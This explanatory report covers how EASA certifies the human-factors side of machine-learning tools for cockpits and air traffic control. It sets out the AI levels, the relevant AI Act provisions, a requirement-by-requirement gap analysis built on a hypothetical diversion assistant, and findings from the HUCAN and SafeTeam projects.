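# Human-factors certification of AI-based aircraft and air traffic systems: dividing tasks, designing interfaces and limiting the cost of explanations

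## How aviation certifies the human side of a system, and where the AI rules stand

Human-factors certification is the part of aviation approval that concerns people. Before a new cockpit system enters service, its maker has to show an authority that the equipment works and that a flight crew can use it safely, both in routine flight and when something goes wrong. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment, and the design practice based on that study. Companies are now developing machine-learning tools for pilots and air traffic controllers, which learn their behaviour from data, whereas older automation follows rules that a programmer wrote. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and writes the technical standards for them. It set up an internal task force on AI in 2018 and has been working out since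 then what it should require of these tools.

### Who applies, who approves, and which documents count

The applicant is the organisation that asks for approval, usually the manufacturer in the case of an aircraft. It proposes how it will meet each requirement that applies, and must supply evidence in the form of analyses, test results and reports of trials with pilots. EASA then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

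In air traffic management, by contrast, the service provider asks to change its "functional system", which in EU law covers equipment, procedures and staff together, and the competent authority approves the change as a whole. EASA notes in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024) that two regulations from 2023 added a separate route for the equipment and for the companies that design and produce it.

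The documents an applicant works with differ in legal force. Binding law consists of the Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, and the more detailed regulations that the European Commission adopts under it, such as the one on initial airworthiness. Certification specifications (CS) are technical standards that EASA issues for a class of product, such as CS-25 for large aeroplanes. A specification binds an applicant only when EASA makes it part of the certification basis, the set of requirements for one particular aircraft type. If a design has a novel feature that the specifications did not foresee, EASA can write a special condition for that project. Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) are not binding. Each describes one way to meet a requirement, and an applicant may propose another if it can show that the result is as good. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft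 Propulsion Systems* (2025) lists specifications, means of compliance and special conditions together as documents that EASA issues, although they differ in legal force.

An aviation safety assessment sets the probability of a failure against the severity of its effect, so that the worst outcomes have to be the rarest. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a circuit board will fail, but nobody can predict the probability that a crew will misread a display, as EASA acknowledges in describing its guidance on crew error. Human factors therefore needed its own requirements. CS 25.1302, the flight-deck requirement that entered CS-25 with Amendment 3, asks for a design that makes errors less likely and helps the crew deal with those that still happen. EASA applies the same requirement to helicopters and, through special conditions, to gas airships and vertical take-off aircraft, but air traffic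 control equipment has no equivalent.

### What a machine-learning tool changes

Authorities judge conventional software by how it is built. Engineers write requirements, break them down into smaller ones, trace each to a piece of code and test the code against it. Authorities accept that this disciplined process, which they call development assurance, has reduced the risk of a harmful error far enough, and they do not assign the finished program a failure rate.

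That chain breaks when a model learns from examples, because no line of code corresponds to a given response. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, says that as a result, performance depends heavily on the training data, requirements may not fully describe behaviour, and a change in operating context or data quality can upset the system. More testing does not solve this, because a finite set of tests cannot certify correct behaviour over a complete and possibly very large space of inputs (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). Researchers have turned to mathematical proof instead. Reluplex, a solver built to verify neural networks, proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a proof covers the network's output, but not whether the person who receives it will understand it.

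EASA's own answer is "learning assurance", which shifts scrutiny towards the data and the learning process. The applicant defines the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to work. It then shows that the data represent those conditions and gives evidence that the model handles cases that were not in its training data. EASA is starting with small steps, and in Issue 02 it accepts only models that stay frozen after approval. Models trained on labelled examples may not be used in items at the two most demanding assurance levels for airborne equipment (A and B) or the two most demanding for air traffic software. Models that learn without labels may be used only at the lower level D or its air traffic equivalent.

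EASA expects that as AI-based systems gradually take over authority, users will lose sight of the logic behind automatic decisions. A system that shares tasks with a pilot may also have to communicate with the pilot in ordinary language. EASA's first AI roadmap, published in February 2020, had a building block called explainability. By Issue 02, that block had expanded into "human factors for AI", which covered explanation alongside teaming, interaction, error, workload and failure. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask whether the role planned for the human is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

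### The AI levels

EASA sorts AI-based systems by how they share authority with the end user, the person who works with the system in operation. Authority here means being able to decide without the other party's approval. EASA starts from a model published in 2000 by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* splits automatable work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. EASA then asks how far the user can check or overrule the system at the deciding and acting stages. The table gives the Issue 02 scheme with EASA's examples, except at Level 3B, where the example is only an illustration.

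| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports perception and analysis | Full | A cockpit display that detects and indicates nearby traffic |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the choice between options | Full | An assistant that works out the best diversion |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts under the user's direction, with tasks divided in advance | Full | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing |
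| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and redivides tasks with the user in real time | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts while a person stands by to override | Limited, upon an alert | A drone fleet whose operator can end one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no end user | None | A cargo drone that nobody monitors |

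A tool's level determines which of EASA's numbered design goals, called objectives, apply to the applicant. A tool moves from 1A to 1B when it helps someone select a course of action, even if the choice is as small as accepting or amending a suggested radio frequency. It reaches 2A when it carries out decisions by itself, though the pilot can still overrule it, for example by going around after the system has decided to land. A tool is also 2A if the pilot makes the decision and the system executes the whole course of action that follows. It reaches 2B when it has some decision-making authority, shares an understanding of the situation with the user, and can take on or hand back tasks along the way. The user must be able to intervene in every decision or action at 2A and 2B, but only where safety requires it at 3A.

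In its overview of the levels, EASA writes that the end user carries out all actions at Level 1. But in its detailed guidance, it allows some automatic action at that level, depending on how the operator plans to use the system, and treats this as irrelevant to the classification. Who makes the decision is therefore a safer guide to the level than who carries out the action. EASA tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher level.

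Before classifying a system, the applicant lists its end users, with their roles and assumed training, and names the goals and broad tasks they will use it for. The applicant also writes a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system in specific scenarios, including ones where the AI performs badly. This document includes the task allocation pattern, which sets out which tasks belong to the person and which to the AI in a given situation. The applicant then does a functional analysis to identify which parts of the system contain a learned model. Finally, the applicant assigns a level based on the broad tasks, not on small internal functions that no user would supervise.

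The level of automation in an ordinary cockpit may change with the phase of flight, but an AI system gets one fixed level, based on its highest capability at any time. A system that collaborates only during cruise would therefore count as 2B for the whole flight.

Current products cluster near the bottom of the scale. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway overrun alerting as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. It is a cockpit tool that helps crews organise information, compare options and notice uncertainty. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the company stresses that the pilot decides. That description would place the tool at Level 1B.

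### What EASA expects to change at each level

In Issue 02, EASA also rates how much each level will change the user's work. It expects no change in interaction at Level 1A. A pilot uses the improved traffic display much like the old one, so the existing interface requirements are enough and the tool needs no special explanation features.

Level 1B brings what EASA calls a medium change. The pilot or controller still makes the decision but must first judge the system's recommendation, which requires usable information on how the system reached it. EASA calls this operational explainability and distinguishes it from the far more technical explanations that developers and accident investigators want. Existing guidance does not cover operational explainability, so EASA wants attributes of a good explanation that designers can build to and assessors can check.

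EASA rates the change at Level 2A as medium too. The system has to report back on its decisions and actions, but it need not hold a conversation. Users need explanations to cooperate with it, and EASA expects designers to balance the detail of those explanations against the effort of absorbing them. EASA plans to adapt the existing human-factors requirements and add criteria for new forms of interaction, for teaming and for the allocation of roles.

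EASA does not treat communication as essential for cooperation, but it is indispensable at Level 2B, because the human and the AI system have to compare their pictures of the situation and may change strategy together. EASA notes that a machine has a representation of the situation but no awareness of it, and keeps "shared situation awareness" only as a convenient phrase. The human-factors guidance for Levels 2A and 2B combines new objectives with adapted older ones. Issue 02 contains no such guidance for Level 3.

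These ratings are a regulator's forecasts, and the one for Level 1A is the easiest to dispute. In 2026 EASA warned that operators may trust the output of learned systems too much or too little. That risk exists whether or not a tool also recommends a decision. A traffic display that misses an aircraft in unusual light could mislead a pilot who relies on it, even though the procedure for using the display has not changed. An applicant at Level 1A would do well to test the assumption of "no change" before relying on it.

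### How Proposed Issue 03 revises the levels

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), it extends the paper to Level 3 and to two more families of techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit knowledge. EASA expects Level 3 to make possible operations where the end user is remote or absent.

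EASA's scale now also includes a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with an end user and without a link to a decision. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog post that describes the draft in detail, gives direct contact with a user as the only boundary between Levels 0 and 1. The new level makes sense from a human-factors point of view, since interface requirements hardly apply to a system without an interface. The blog post also uses "human-AI teaming" only for Level 2B, whereas Issue 02 used the term for all of Level 2.

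For Level 3, the post describes two forms of supervision. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system imitates a human supervisor. The draft also introduces a "net safety benefit", under which an AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, within firm limits and never for the most catastrophic failures. If the account is accurate, EASA has softened its position, because Issue 02 ruled out lowering the assurance level of any item inside a machine-learning component.

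### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets duties for high-risk AI in many sectors, but applies to certified aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the aviation Basic Regulation. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. An aircraft maker would therefore comply with them through aviation rules, with EASA as the authority, and would not need a separate approval. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) described this mechanism when the clause was still Article 81 of a draft, and named airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft as the fields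 it would affect.

Article 14, on human oversight, matters most for human factors. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Most of this is familiar to cockpit designers. In the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA representative Waller links the agency's ethics objectives to Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the Act and marks over-reliance to be moved from the ethics guidance to the human-factors guidance.

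Level 3 fits Article 14 less comfortably. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy that article. A person is still the final overseer under remote oversight, but a machine takes that role under delegated oversight, and it is hard to see how a machine counts as a natural person. EASA may have some leeway, because under Article 108 rule-makers must take the requirements into account but need not copy them. How much leeway it has is a legal question that the draft alone cannot settle.

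In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify its digital rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline updated in October 2026, accordingly gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

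The AI Act's requirements still reach aviation through aviation law after the amendment. In September 2026, more than two months after the Council's approval, EASA still described Article 108 as the link between the Act and the Basic Regulation. The new dates matter less to an aviation applicant than to a maker of recruitment software, because the requirements become concrete in aviation only when EASA and the Commission finish their own rules. But the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus named the Basic Regulation alongside the AI Act as a law to amend, so the current consolidated text of the Basic Regulation is a safer source for the exact duty than the 2024 wording of Article 108.

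### From concept paper to rule

EASA's first concept paper, published in December 2021, covered Level 1. A draft that added Level 2 followed in February 2023, and the final version, Issue 02, appeared on 6 March 2024. It supplies the technical basis for rulemaking task RMT.0742, the formal project for turning the guidance into rules. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts. EASA is to propose a general framework in response to the AI Act, write generic means of compliance and guidance for it, adapt the rules of the aviation domains that Article 108 names, and then adapt those of other domains, such as aerodromes. The regulations to be amended include those on initial airworthiness, air operations and the licensing of air traffic controllers.

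EASA published a draft of the general framework for comment on 10 November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the title as detailed specifications with associated means of compliance and guidance material. EASA issues documents of this type itself, and the terms of reference list them separately from the Commission's regulations. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the content as technology-independent requirements that are separate from the existing rules. A second proposal is meant to connect the framework to the regulations of each domain. Until it does, the specifications will have no firm basis in the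 rules for cockpits or control rooms.

The timetable has slipped a little. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period, which would have ended in February 2026, but comments closed in March. In September, Ryan found that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA had also not yet issued its second proposal, which it had planned for 2026. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 were due by 12 August 2026, and EASA describes that paper as the last one planned in its current roadmap. Waller's slides show the consolidation phase running until 2027.

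None of these AI documents binds applicants in general. EASA says Issue 02 is not "definitive or detailed guidance", Proposed Issue 03 is a consultation draft, and NPA 2025-07 is a proposal. The US position is similarly early. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the documents from both EASA and the Federal Aviation Administration as initial guidance. Today, European applicants must comply with the Basic Regulation, the Commission's regulations under it and the certification basis of the individual project.

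The concept papers can still become binding through special conditions. EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the first two papers to certification projects this way. So an applicant with a Level 1 cockpit tool can start from CS 25.1302, which EASA considers a valid initial framework for that level. An applicant with a Level 2 tool should expect EASA to add further requirements based on Issue 02.

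## Checking which existing requirements fit an AI tool

EASA added CS 25.1302 to its specifications for large aeroplanes in 2007, with conventional automation in mind. An applicant who starts from it today has to determine how much of it suits a system that learned its behaviour from data.

### The procedure

1. Describe what the tool does, who uses it and for which tasks.
2. Set its AI level from the authority it has over decisions.
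3. List the rules that apply to it, including those for related equipment and for the crew as a whole.
4. Mark each rule as fitting, needing adaptation or missing.

Applicants certifying cockpit systems already do much of this. EASA rewrote the AMC to CS 25.1302 in Amendment 28 of its *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023). Under the new text, the statement of intended function should be specific enough to evaluate. "Enhances situational awareness" is too vague because it describes both a terrain map and a primary flight display. The applicant should say what the crew will decide with the information, what else they will need to look at, and what abilities they are assumed to have. The first two objectives in Issue 02 of the AI Concept Paper, CO-01 and CO-02, call for nearly the same information, so one description can serve both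 documents.

For the third step, the AMC lists other specifications that relate to the flight deck, including those on alerts and minimum crew. It also calls for a compliance matrix that pairs each design item with every human-factors requirement that applies to it, so the applicant can verify each pair.

The marks in the fourth step can go straight into that matrix. A rule fits if the applicant can meet it with the published means of compliance. It needs adaptation if its aim still makes sense but the published means do not show how to achieve it. A requirement is missing if the crew needs something from the tool that no rule requires.

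The applicant must also propose how closely to examine each item, based on how integrated, complex and novel it is. The AMC has six questions about novelty, such as whether the item introduces a new way for the crew to interact with the system. An applicant who answers "no" must name an earlier certified product as the reference, which will be hard for the first AI tool on a flight deck. A completely new function can require close scrutiny even if every other answer is "no".

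### Three versions of a diversion assistant

If snow closes an airliner's destination an hour before landing, the two pilots need another airport that they can reach with the fuel on board and that has a long enough runway and acceptable weather. Preferably, the airline can also look after the passengers there. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes a prototype assistant for choosing that airport, from the EU research project HAIKU. It takes into account aircraft category, runway length, fuel, distance and passengers' connections. A company could build such an assistant in at least three ways.

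**Advising (Level 1B).** A learned model predicts conditions at each airport for the time of arrival, and a display shows the best three in ranked order. The pilots pick one or none, and enter the new route themselves.

At Level 2A, the assistant acts under a division of tasks that the concept of operations fixes in advance. The captain picks the airport. The assistant then loads the route into the flight management system, sets up the approach and messages the airline, reporting each step. The captain can stop the assistant at any point.

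**Negotiating (Level 2B).** The pilots and the assistant work out the diversion together by voice. The assistant objects to the captain's choice because it predicts a strong crosswind, and changes its proposal when told that a passenger needs a hospital. If an engine problem then occupies both pilots, the assistant takes over route planning, including the decision to fly around a storm, and hands the task back when they ask.

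Conversation alone does not put a tool at Level 2B. In HAIKU's prototype, the crew negotiates with the AI but remains in charge throughout. An assistant that can challenge the captain's decisions but makes none itself would be closer to Level 1B, although EASA's advice to assume the higher level in case of doubt could lead to a higher classification.

### Controls and information: CS 25.1302(a)

CS 25.1302 covers installed equipment that pilots use from their normal seats. The applicant must show that a qualified crew trained on the equipment can safely perform the tasks associated with its intended function. A diversion app on a pilot's own tablet is not installed equipment, so the air operations rules would govern it.

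Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information the crew needs for those tasks. EASA adjusted the wording in Amendment 28 after a consultation in which the flight-deck item drew 98 of 175 comments, according to EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-07* (2023). The substance has hardly changed since 2007.

The necessary information is harder to define for an advisory tool based on machine learning than for a fuel gauge, which only has to show the fuel quantity. A pilot who gets a ranking of three airports needs more than their names to judge whether the ranking is good. The pilot may need to know the main reasons for it, the age of the weather data, and whether the flight is still within the conditions the model was designed for. The aim of paragraph (a) covers all this, but the AMC gives no method for deciding how much of it a crew needs. EASA's objectives on operational explainability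 are meant to provide one.

The controls pilots need depend on the tool's level. At 1B, they need little more than a way to dismiss the advice or ask for other options. At 2A, they also need a way to stop the sequence and see which steps are complete. At 2B, they must be able to take back a task and see whether they or the tool is now doing it.

### Clarity and usability: CS 25.1302(b)

Paragraph (b), as quoted in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, sets three requirements. Controls and information must be clear and unambiguous, at a resolution and precision that suit the task. The crew must be able to reach and use them in a way that suits the urgency, frequency and duration of their tasks. Where safety depends on it, the crew must also be aware of how their actions affect the aircraft.

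Most of this works for the display of the 1B assistant, since the existing guidance on labels, symbols and menus applies to a list of airports like any other list. Precision is harder to deal with, because a model can output a suitability score of 87.3 for one airport and 86.9 for another when the difference is meaningless. An applicant therefore has to show that the display is no more precise than the model's accuracy justifies, but the AMC's guidance on controls and labels does not explain how to do that for a learned prediction.

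Paragraph (b) is much harder to apply to speech. The AMC lists voice-activated controls as a type of control device, so a small set of fixed commands is within its scope. But it also calls for the applicant to evaluate the consequences of operating each control and show that they are predictable and obvious. A rotary knob has a limited number of settings, but nobody can list everything a captain might say to an assistant that accepts ordinary language. A spoken interface also has no visible menu, so the crew cannot see what it can do.

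The AMC also calls for the controls needed for safe flight to remain usable in severe vibration and extreme lighting. Comparable tests for speech would involve noise, oxygen masks, and two pilots and a controller talking at once. Under the AMC, an analysis of environmental factors is already necessary but not sufficient for a new type of control.

The third part of paragraph (b) concerns the crew's awareness of the effects of their actions, which an adaptive tool can obscure. If the assistant treats a rejected airport as a sign of the captain's preferences, that rejection may change a ranking twenty minutes later. Freezing the model at approval does not prevent this, because a frozen model can still take the crew's earlier choices as input.

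One passage in the AMC applies well to Level 2B. Where two controls can affect the same thing, the crew must be able to tell which one is working and whose input has priority. EASA was thinking of cases such as two cursor devices on a shared display, but the same problem arises when a pilot and an assistant can both change the route.

### Predictable behaviour and the means to intervene: CS 25.1302(c)

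Paragraph (c) requires the "operationally relevant behaviour" of equipment to be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew to be able to intervene in a way appropriate to the task. The AMC distinguishes this behaviour from the system's internal functional logic, much of which the crew neither knows nor needs to know. For example, a pilot has to know what the autopilot will do next, but not how its software calculates it.

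That separation is hard to maintain for a learned adviser. A frozen model may well give the same answer whenever it receives the same data, which an engineer could call predictable, but a pilot never sees exactly the same data twice. If a small change in forecast visibility swaps the first and second airports, the ranking will look arbitrary unless the pilot learns that visibility was the deciding factor. Some of the logic therefore becomes operationally relevant. The clause still makes sense, but the applicant has to argue that the tool is predictable to the pilot, and repeatable software is not enough to establish that.

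EASA's own material also contains a conflict. Objective HF-25 in Issue 02 covers systems that automatically change how they communicate based on the user's state and the situation. A display that switches to speech when it classifies the pilot as overloaded may help, but it is also less predictable. An applicant who adopts HF-25 has to show that the adaptation follows a pattern pilots can learn.

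The right to intervene is easy to satisfy at 1B, where the pilots can ignore the list. At 2A, some steps are harder to undo. The captain can delete a route from the flight management system but cannot recall a message that the airline has already received. An applicant could have the assistant pause before any step that it cannot reverse.

The AMC defines automation as the autonomous execution of a task that begins with a high-level control action by the crew. This covers the 2A assistant, which starts when the captain selects an airport. It does not fully cover the negotiating 2B version, which may start a task by itself. The pilots can intervene in that version's decisions only if they notice it is making them, and the AMC does not specify how an applicant should prove that they would notice and intervene in time.

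### Error management: CS 25.1302(d)

Under paragraph (d), equipment must, as far as practicable, let the crew manage errors that designers can reasonably expect in service, assuming the crew acts in good faith. The paragraph does not cover skill-related errors in manual flying.

The AMC's definition of human error includes incorrect decisions as well as wrong keystrokes and omissions, so a captain who accepts a bad recommendation has made an error under that definition. The AMC also counts hesitation, doubt and poor strategy as performance problems that a design can cause. It uses the term catachresis for using a tool in a way its designer did not intend, such as consulting the diversion assistant for ordinary weather checks.

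Errors that a pilot and an AI assistant make together are hard to detect. If a pilot types a runway that does not exist, the system can reject the entry. But if the assistant recommends an airport based on a wrong forecast and the pilot agrees, their choices match and nothing looks wrong. The assistant cannot easily flag an error that it introduced. An independent check would help, such as a conventional calculation of fuel and runway length that does not use the learned model. Issue 02 has added objectives for errors that arise from interaction between people and AI, so EASA evidently does not think the older guidance covers them fully.

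EASA's older AMC noted that authorities had accepted designs known to cause errors on the grounds that training or procedures would reduce the risk, and warned that this could often be inappropriate. A warning in the manual to "always verify the AI's advice" would be a very weak way for an applicant to comply with paragraph (d).

### Alerts: CS 25.1322

CS 25.1322 sets the rules for flight crew alerts. It sorts them by urgency into warnings, which need immediate awareness and an immediate response; cautions, which allow a slightly later response; and advisories. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses. Alerts must disappear when the condition that caused them ends, and designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

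A tool that only answers when asked may never raise an alert, in which case CS 25.1322 hardly affects it. But the diversion assistant might announce that the destination will probably close within forty minutes, a condition that does not exist yet and may never exist. The categories in CS 25.1322 rank alerts by how fast the crew must respond and do not account for how likely the event is. If a prediction hovers around its threshold, the alert could also appear and vanish repeatedly without breaking the rule that an alert must end when its cause does.

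The threshold is a human-factors decision as much as a technical one. A low threshold causes more false alarms, so pilots learn to ignore the assistant, while a high one causes it to miss closures or report them too late to be useful. The European project SafeTeam met this problem with a cockpit tool that predicts unstable approaches. According to the SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), the threshold and the amount of notice still had to be worked out with pilots, safety managers and human-factors specialists.

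The rule also affects the ordinary interface, because it limits the use of red and amber for anything other than alerts. A design that colours unsuitable airports red might not comply. A speaking assistant has to stop talking when a terrain warning sounds. The existing hierarchy determines which message takes priority, but the applicant has to extend it to cover sentences the assistant has already started.

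### Minimum crew and workload: CS 25.1523 and Appendix D

CS 25.1523 requires the applicant to establish the smallest crew that can operate the aircraft safely, given the workload on each member. Appendix D to CS-25 gives the criteria. It lists six basic functions that create workload: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the systems, and making command decisions. It also lists factors to assess, such as the degree and duration of concentrated effort, the degree of automation and the possible incapacitation of a pilot.

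The AMC to CS 25.1302 warns against confusing that requirement with CS 25.1523, under which the applicant measures workload to decide how many pilots the aircraft needs. Under CS 25.1302, high workload is one of many signs that an interface may be hard to use, and a good workload score does not prove compliance.

The diversion assistant saves the pilots from collecting weather reports for a dozen airports, but adds the work of checking its answer. Appendix D can account for this checking because it is concentrated mental effort. As long as two pilots remain on board and could manage the diversion without the tool, the applicant does not need the AI to justify the crew size, so CS 25.1523 fits both the 1B and 2A versions.

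It fits much less well if an applicant uses the AI to argue for a smaller crew. If a virtual co-pilot, EASA's example of Level 2B, fails, the minimum crew loses help it depends on. Appendix D treats automation as something that reduces the pilots' workload, and incapacitation as something that happens to a human pilot. It has no criterion for a machine that makes some of the command decisions and can itself fail. The operating rules would also have to change, and EASA expects to revise at least the specific rules on operational procedures and aircrew for Level 2B.

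### The resulting marks

EASA has not published a clause-by-clause verdict of this kind, and an applicant would have to defend each entry. For the three versions of the diversion assistant, the matrix might look like this:

| Requirement | Advising (1B) | Fixed division of tasks (2A) | Negotiating (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1302(a), controls and information | Adapt: decide what a pilot needs to judge the advice | Adapt: add a way to stop the sequence and see its progress | Adapt: add a way to take back tasks |
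| CS 25.1302(b), clarity and usability | Fits, except for precision | Fits, except for precision | Missing: guidance on open conversation |
| CS 25.1302(c), behaviour and intervention | Adapt: show predictability to pilots | Adapt: deal with steps that nobody can reverse | Missing: guidance on tasks the system starts itself |
| CS 25.1302(d), errors | Adapt: catch bad advice that pilots accept | Adapt: also catch wrong steps after a right decision | Adapt, with new guidance on misunderstandings |
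| CS 25.1322, alerts | Fits if the tool raises none | Adapt for predictions | Adapt for predictions and for speech |
| CS 25.1523 and Appendix D, crew | Fits with two pilots | Fits with two pilots | Missing if a smaller crew depends on it |

In an annex to Issue 02, EASA anticipates no impact on the certification rules for Levels 1A, 1B and 2A, but expects Level 2B to require new general guidance and possibly changes to the certification specifications. This forecast is compatible with the new and adapted objectives for 2A in the body of the paper if the rules stay as they are and only the means of compliance change. The annex does say that requirements such as CS 25.1302 remain valid, provided that EASA and industry develop additional means and standards.

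For the first projects, EASA can fill the gaps with a special condition or record an agreed approach in a Certification Review Item (CRI), a document that deals with one issue in one certification project. The maker of the 1B assistant could probably manage with just a CRI, but the maker of the 2B assistant should expect both.

### Air traffic management has no equivalent rule

Anyone approving a similar tool for air traffic controllers cannot start with this kind of matrix, because air traffic control has no equivalent of CS 25.1302. The main regulation, (EU) 2017/373, sets common requirements for providers of air traffic services. When a provider changes its functional system, it must assess the safety of the whole change, including the people it affects.

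EASA notes that this requires the provider to consider people from a safety perspective, but not necessarily from a human-factors one. The regulation covers some human topics, such as fatigue, stress, rostering and psychoactive substances, but none of these concerns equipment design. EASA concludes that it cannot attach human-factors requirements for AI to any existing requirement that covers the whole air traffic domain.

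Suppose a conflict-detection display puts its explanation three menus deep, so controllers stop consulting it. An assessor could object to the same design in a cockpit under CS 25.1302(b), because the information is not usable in the time available. But in a control room, the provider might find that controllers work just as safely without the explanation, and the change could pass its safety assessment.

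Providers of other services, such as communication or surveillance, have an even narrower duty. They carry out a "safety support assessment", which shows that the service will behave as specified in its intended context. This assessment does not improve a specification that leaves out the user.

The SafeTeam Consortium reads Regulation 2017/373 differently from EASA, listing human-factors integration and system usability among the subjects the regulation gives guidance on. EASA's reading is safer for an applicant, because EASA discusses the relevant provision on safety assessment and explains why it falls short, while SafeTeam cites no clause. SafeTeam is more convincing when it says that the service provider would have to validate the tool under its own safety management system.

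To fill the gap, EASA refers applicants to voluntary methods, including the Human Performance Assessment Process from SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme, and the Human Factors Case from Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management. For Britain, SafeTeam recommends two UK Civil Aviation Authority documents, CAP 670 on air traffic safety requirements and CAP 1377 on automation. A provider can adopt one of these and agree with its authority at the start that the results will count as evidence. Without such an agreement, the project can go ahead despite a poor result.

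This may change, because EASA intends to amend Regulation 2017/373 and the two 2023 regulations on air traffic equipment, among others, in its AI rulemaking. Until then, EASA considers that the air traffic rules allow both Level 1 and Level 2 tools. A provider can therefore introduce such a tool without meeting any specific human-factors design standard.

### What the HUCAN and SafeTeam gap analyses found

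Two European projects have compared AI tools or methods with the existing framework. HUCAN compared documents, while SafeTeam took three prototypes to regulators.

In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues compared EASA's Issue 02 with the SESAR Project Handbook, which tells research teams how to develop and validate air traffic technology. The comparison covered operational concept, safety, security, human factors and ethics. For each area, they used a checklist to compare aims, documents, participants and timing, looking for gaps and duplicated work. They then drafted guidelines on where the two processes could share evidence.

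Lanzi and colleagues found that SESAR and EASA each have human-factors elements that the other lacks. SESAR has a structured process with practical tools, tied to the maturity of the technology. EASA has objectives for AI but no standardised methods for assessing human factors and no performance indicators specific to AI. Lanzi and colleagues suggest adding measures of teaming, trust and explanation quality to SESAR's assessments, which could then serve as evidence for EASA's objectives. A developer of tools for air traffic controllers could then collect certification evidence during research instead of starting again afterwards.

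The team checked whether the two processes covered the same objectives. They deliberately left out certification specifications, which they consider EASA's responsibility, so the analysis does not assess CS 25.1302, an omission that matters for cockpit applicants. The team also calls its guidelines preliminary. An expert group that included EASA found the gap analysis useful, but developers had trouble applying HUCAN's wider assessment process and asked for operational guidelines.

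SafeTeam's regulators based their work on actual tools. The UK authority reviewed an assistant for en-route air traffic control in an online workshop and tried the unstable-approach tool in a simulator in Munich. Spain's aviation authority, AESA, assessed a tool that calculates the risk of mid-air collisions for drone flights.

The air traffic tool forecasts how complex the traffic will be, before controllers have to handle it. The reviewers found that national authorities have no dedicated route for certifying a tool that only advises at this stage. They also found no way to detect whether the model's forecasts were getting worse, and no display of uncertainty. No one had settled how the developer, the service provider and the controller would share responsibility for a decision based on a bad forecast.

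The cockpit tool had a more basic problem. It showed a text message when it predicted an unstable approach but did not suggest what to do, and pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise such approaches themselves and know how to correct them. The first step of the procedure, describing the function and its users, should reveal this before anyone builds an interface. A message that repeats what pilots already know gives them more to read but no "necessary" information. The data also came from a limited set of airports and airlines and only from the Airbus A320 family, so the reviewers questioned how widely the predictions would hold.

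The drone tool maps air risk using the positions that aircraft broadcast. It marks the risk as unknown in areas that no receiver covers, and AESA worried that operators would read these areas as low-risk. The label is accurate, since the tool has no data there, but it also needs to be clear and unambiguous, as CS 25.1302(b) requires in a cockpit. AESA also recommended that EASA write acceptable means of compliance for risk estimates based on traffic data, with minimum standards for data quality.

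SafeTeam concluded that it was too early to take a regulatory position on any of the three tools. The reviews are still informative, because most of the human-factors faults were ordinary ones that a careful reader of existing principles would find. Model drift is an exception. Conventional software does not become less accurate when traffic patterns change, and a one-time assessment of the interface would not detect drift.

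### The position in the United States

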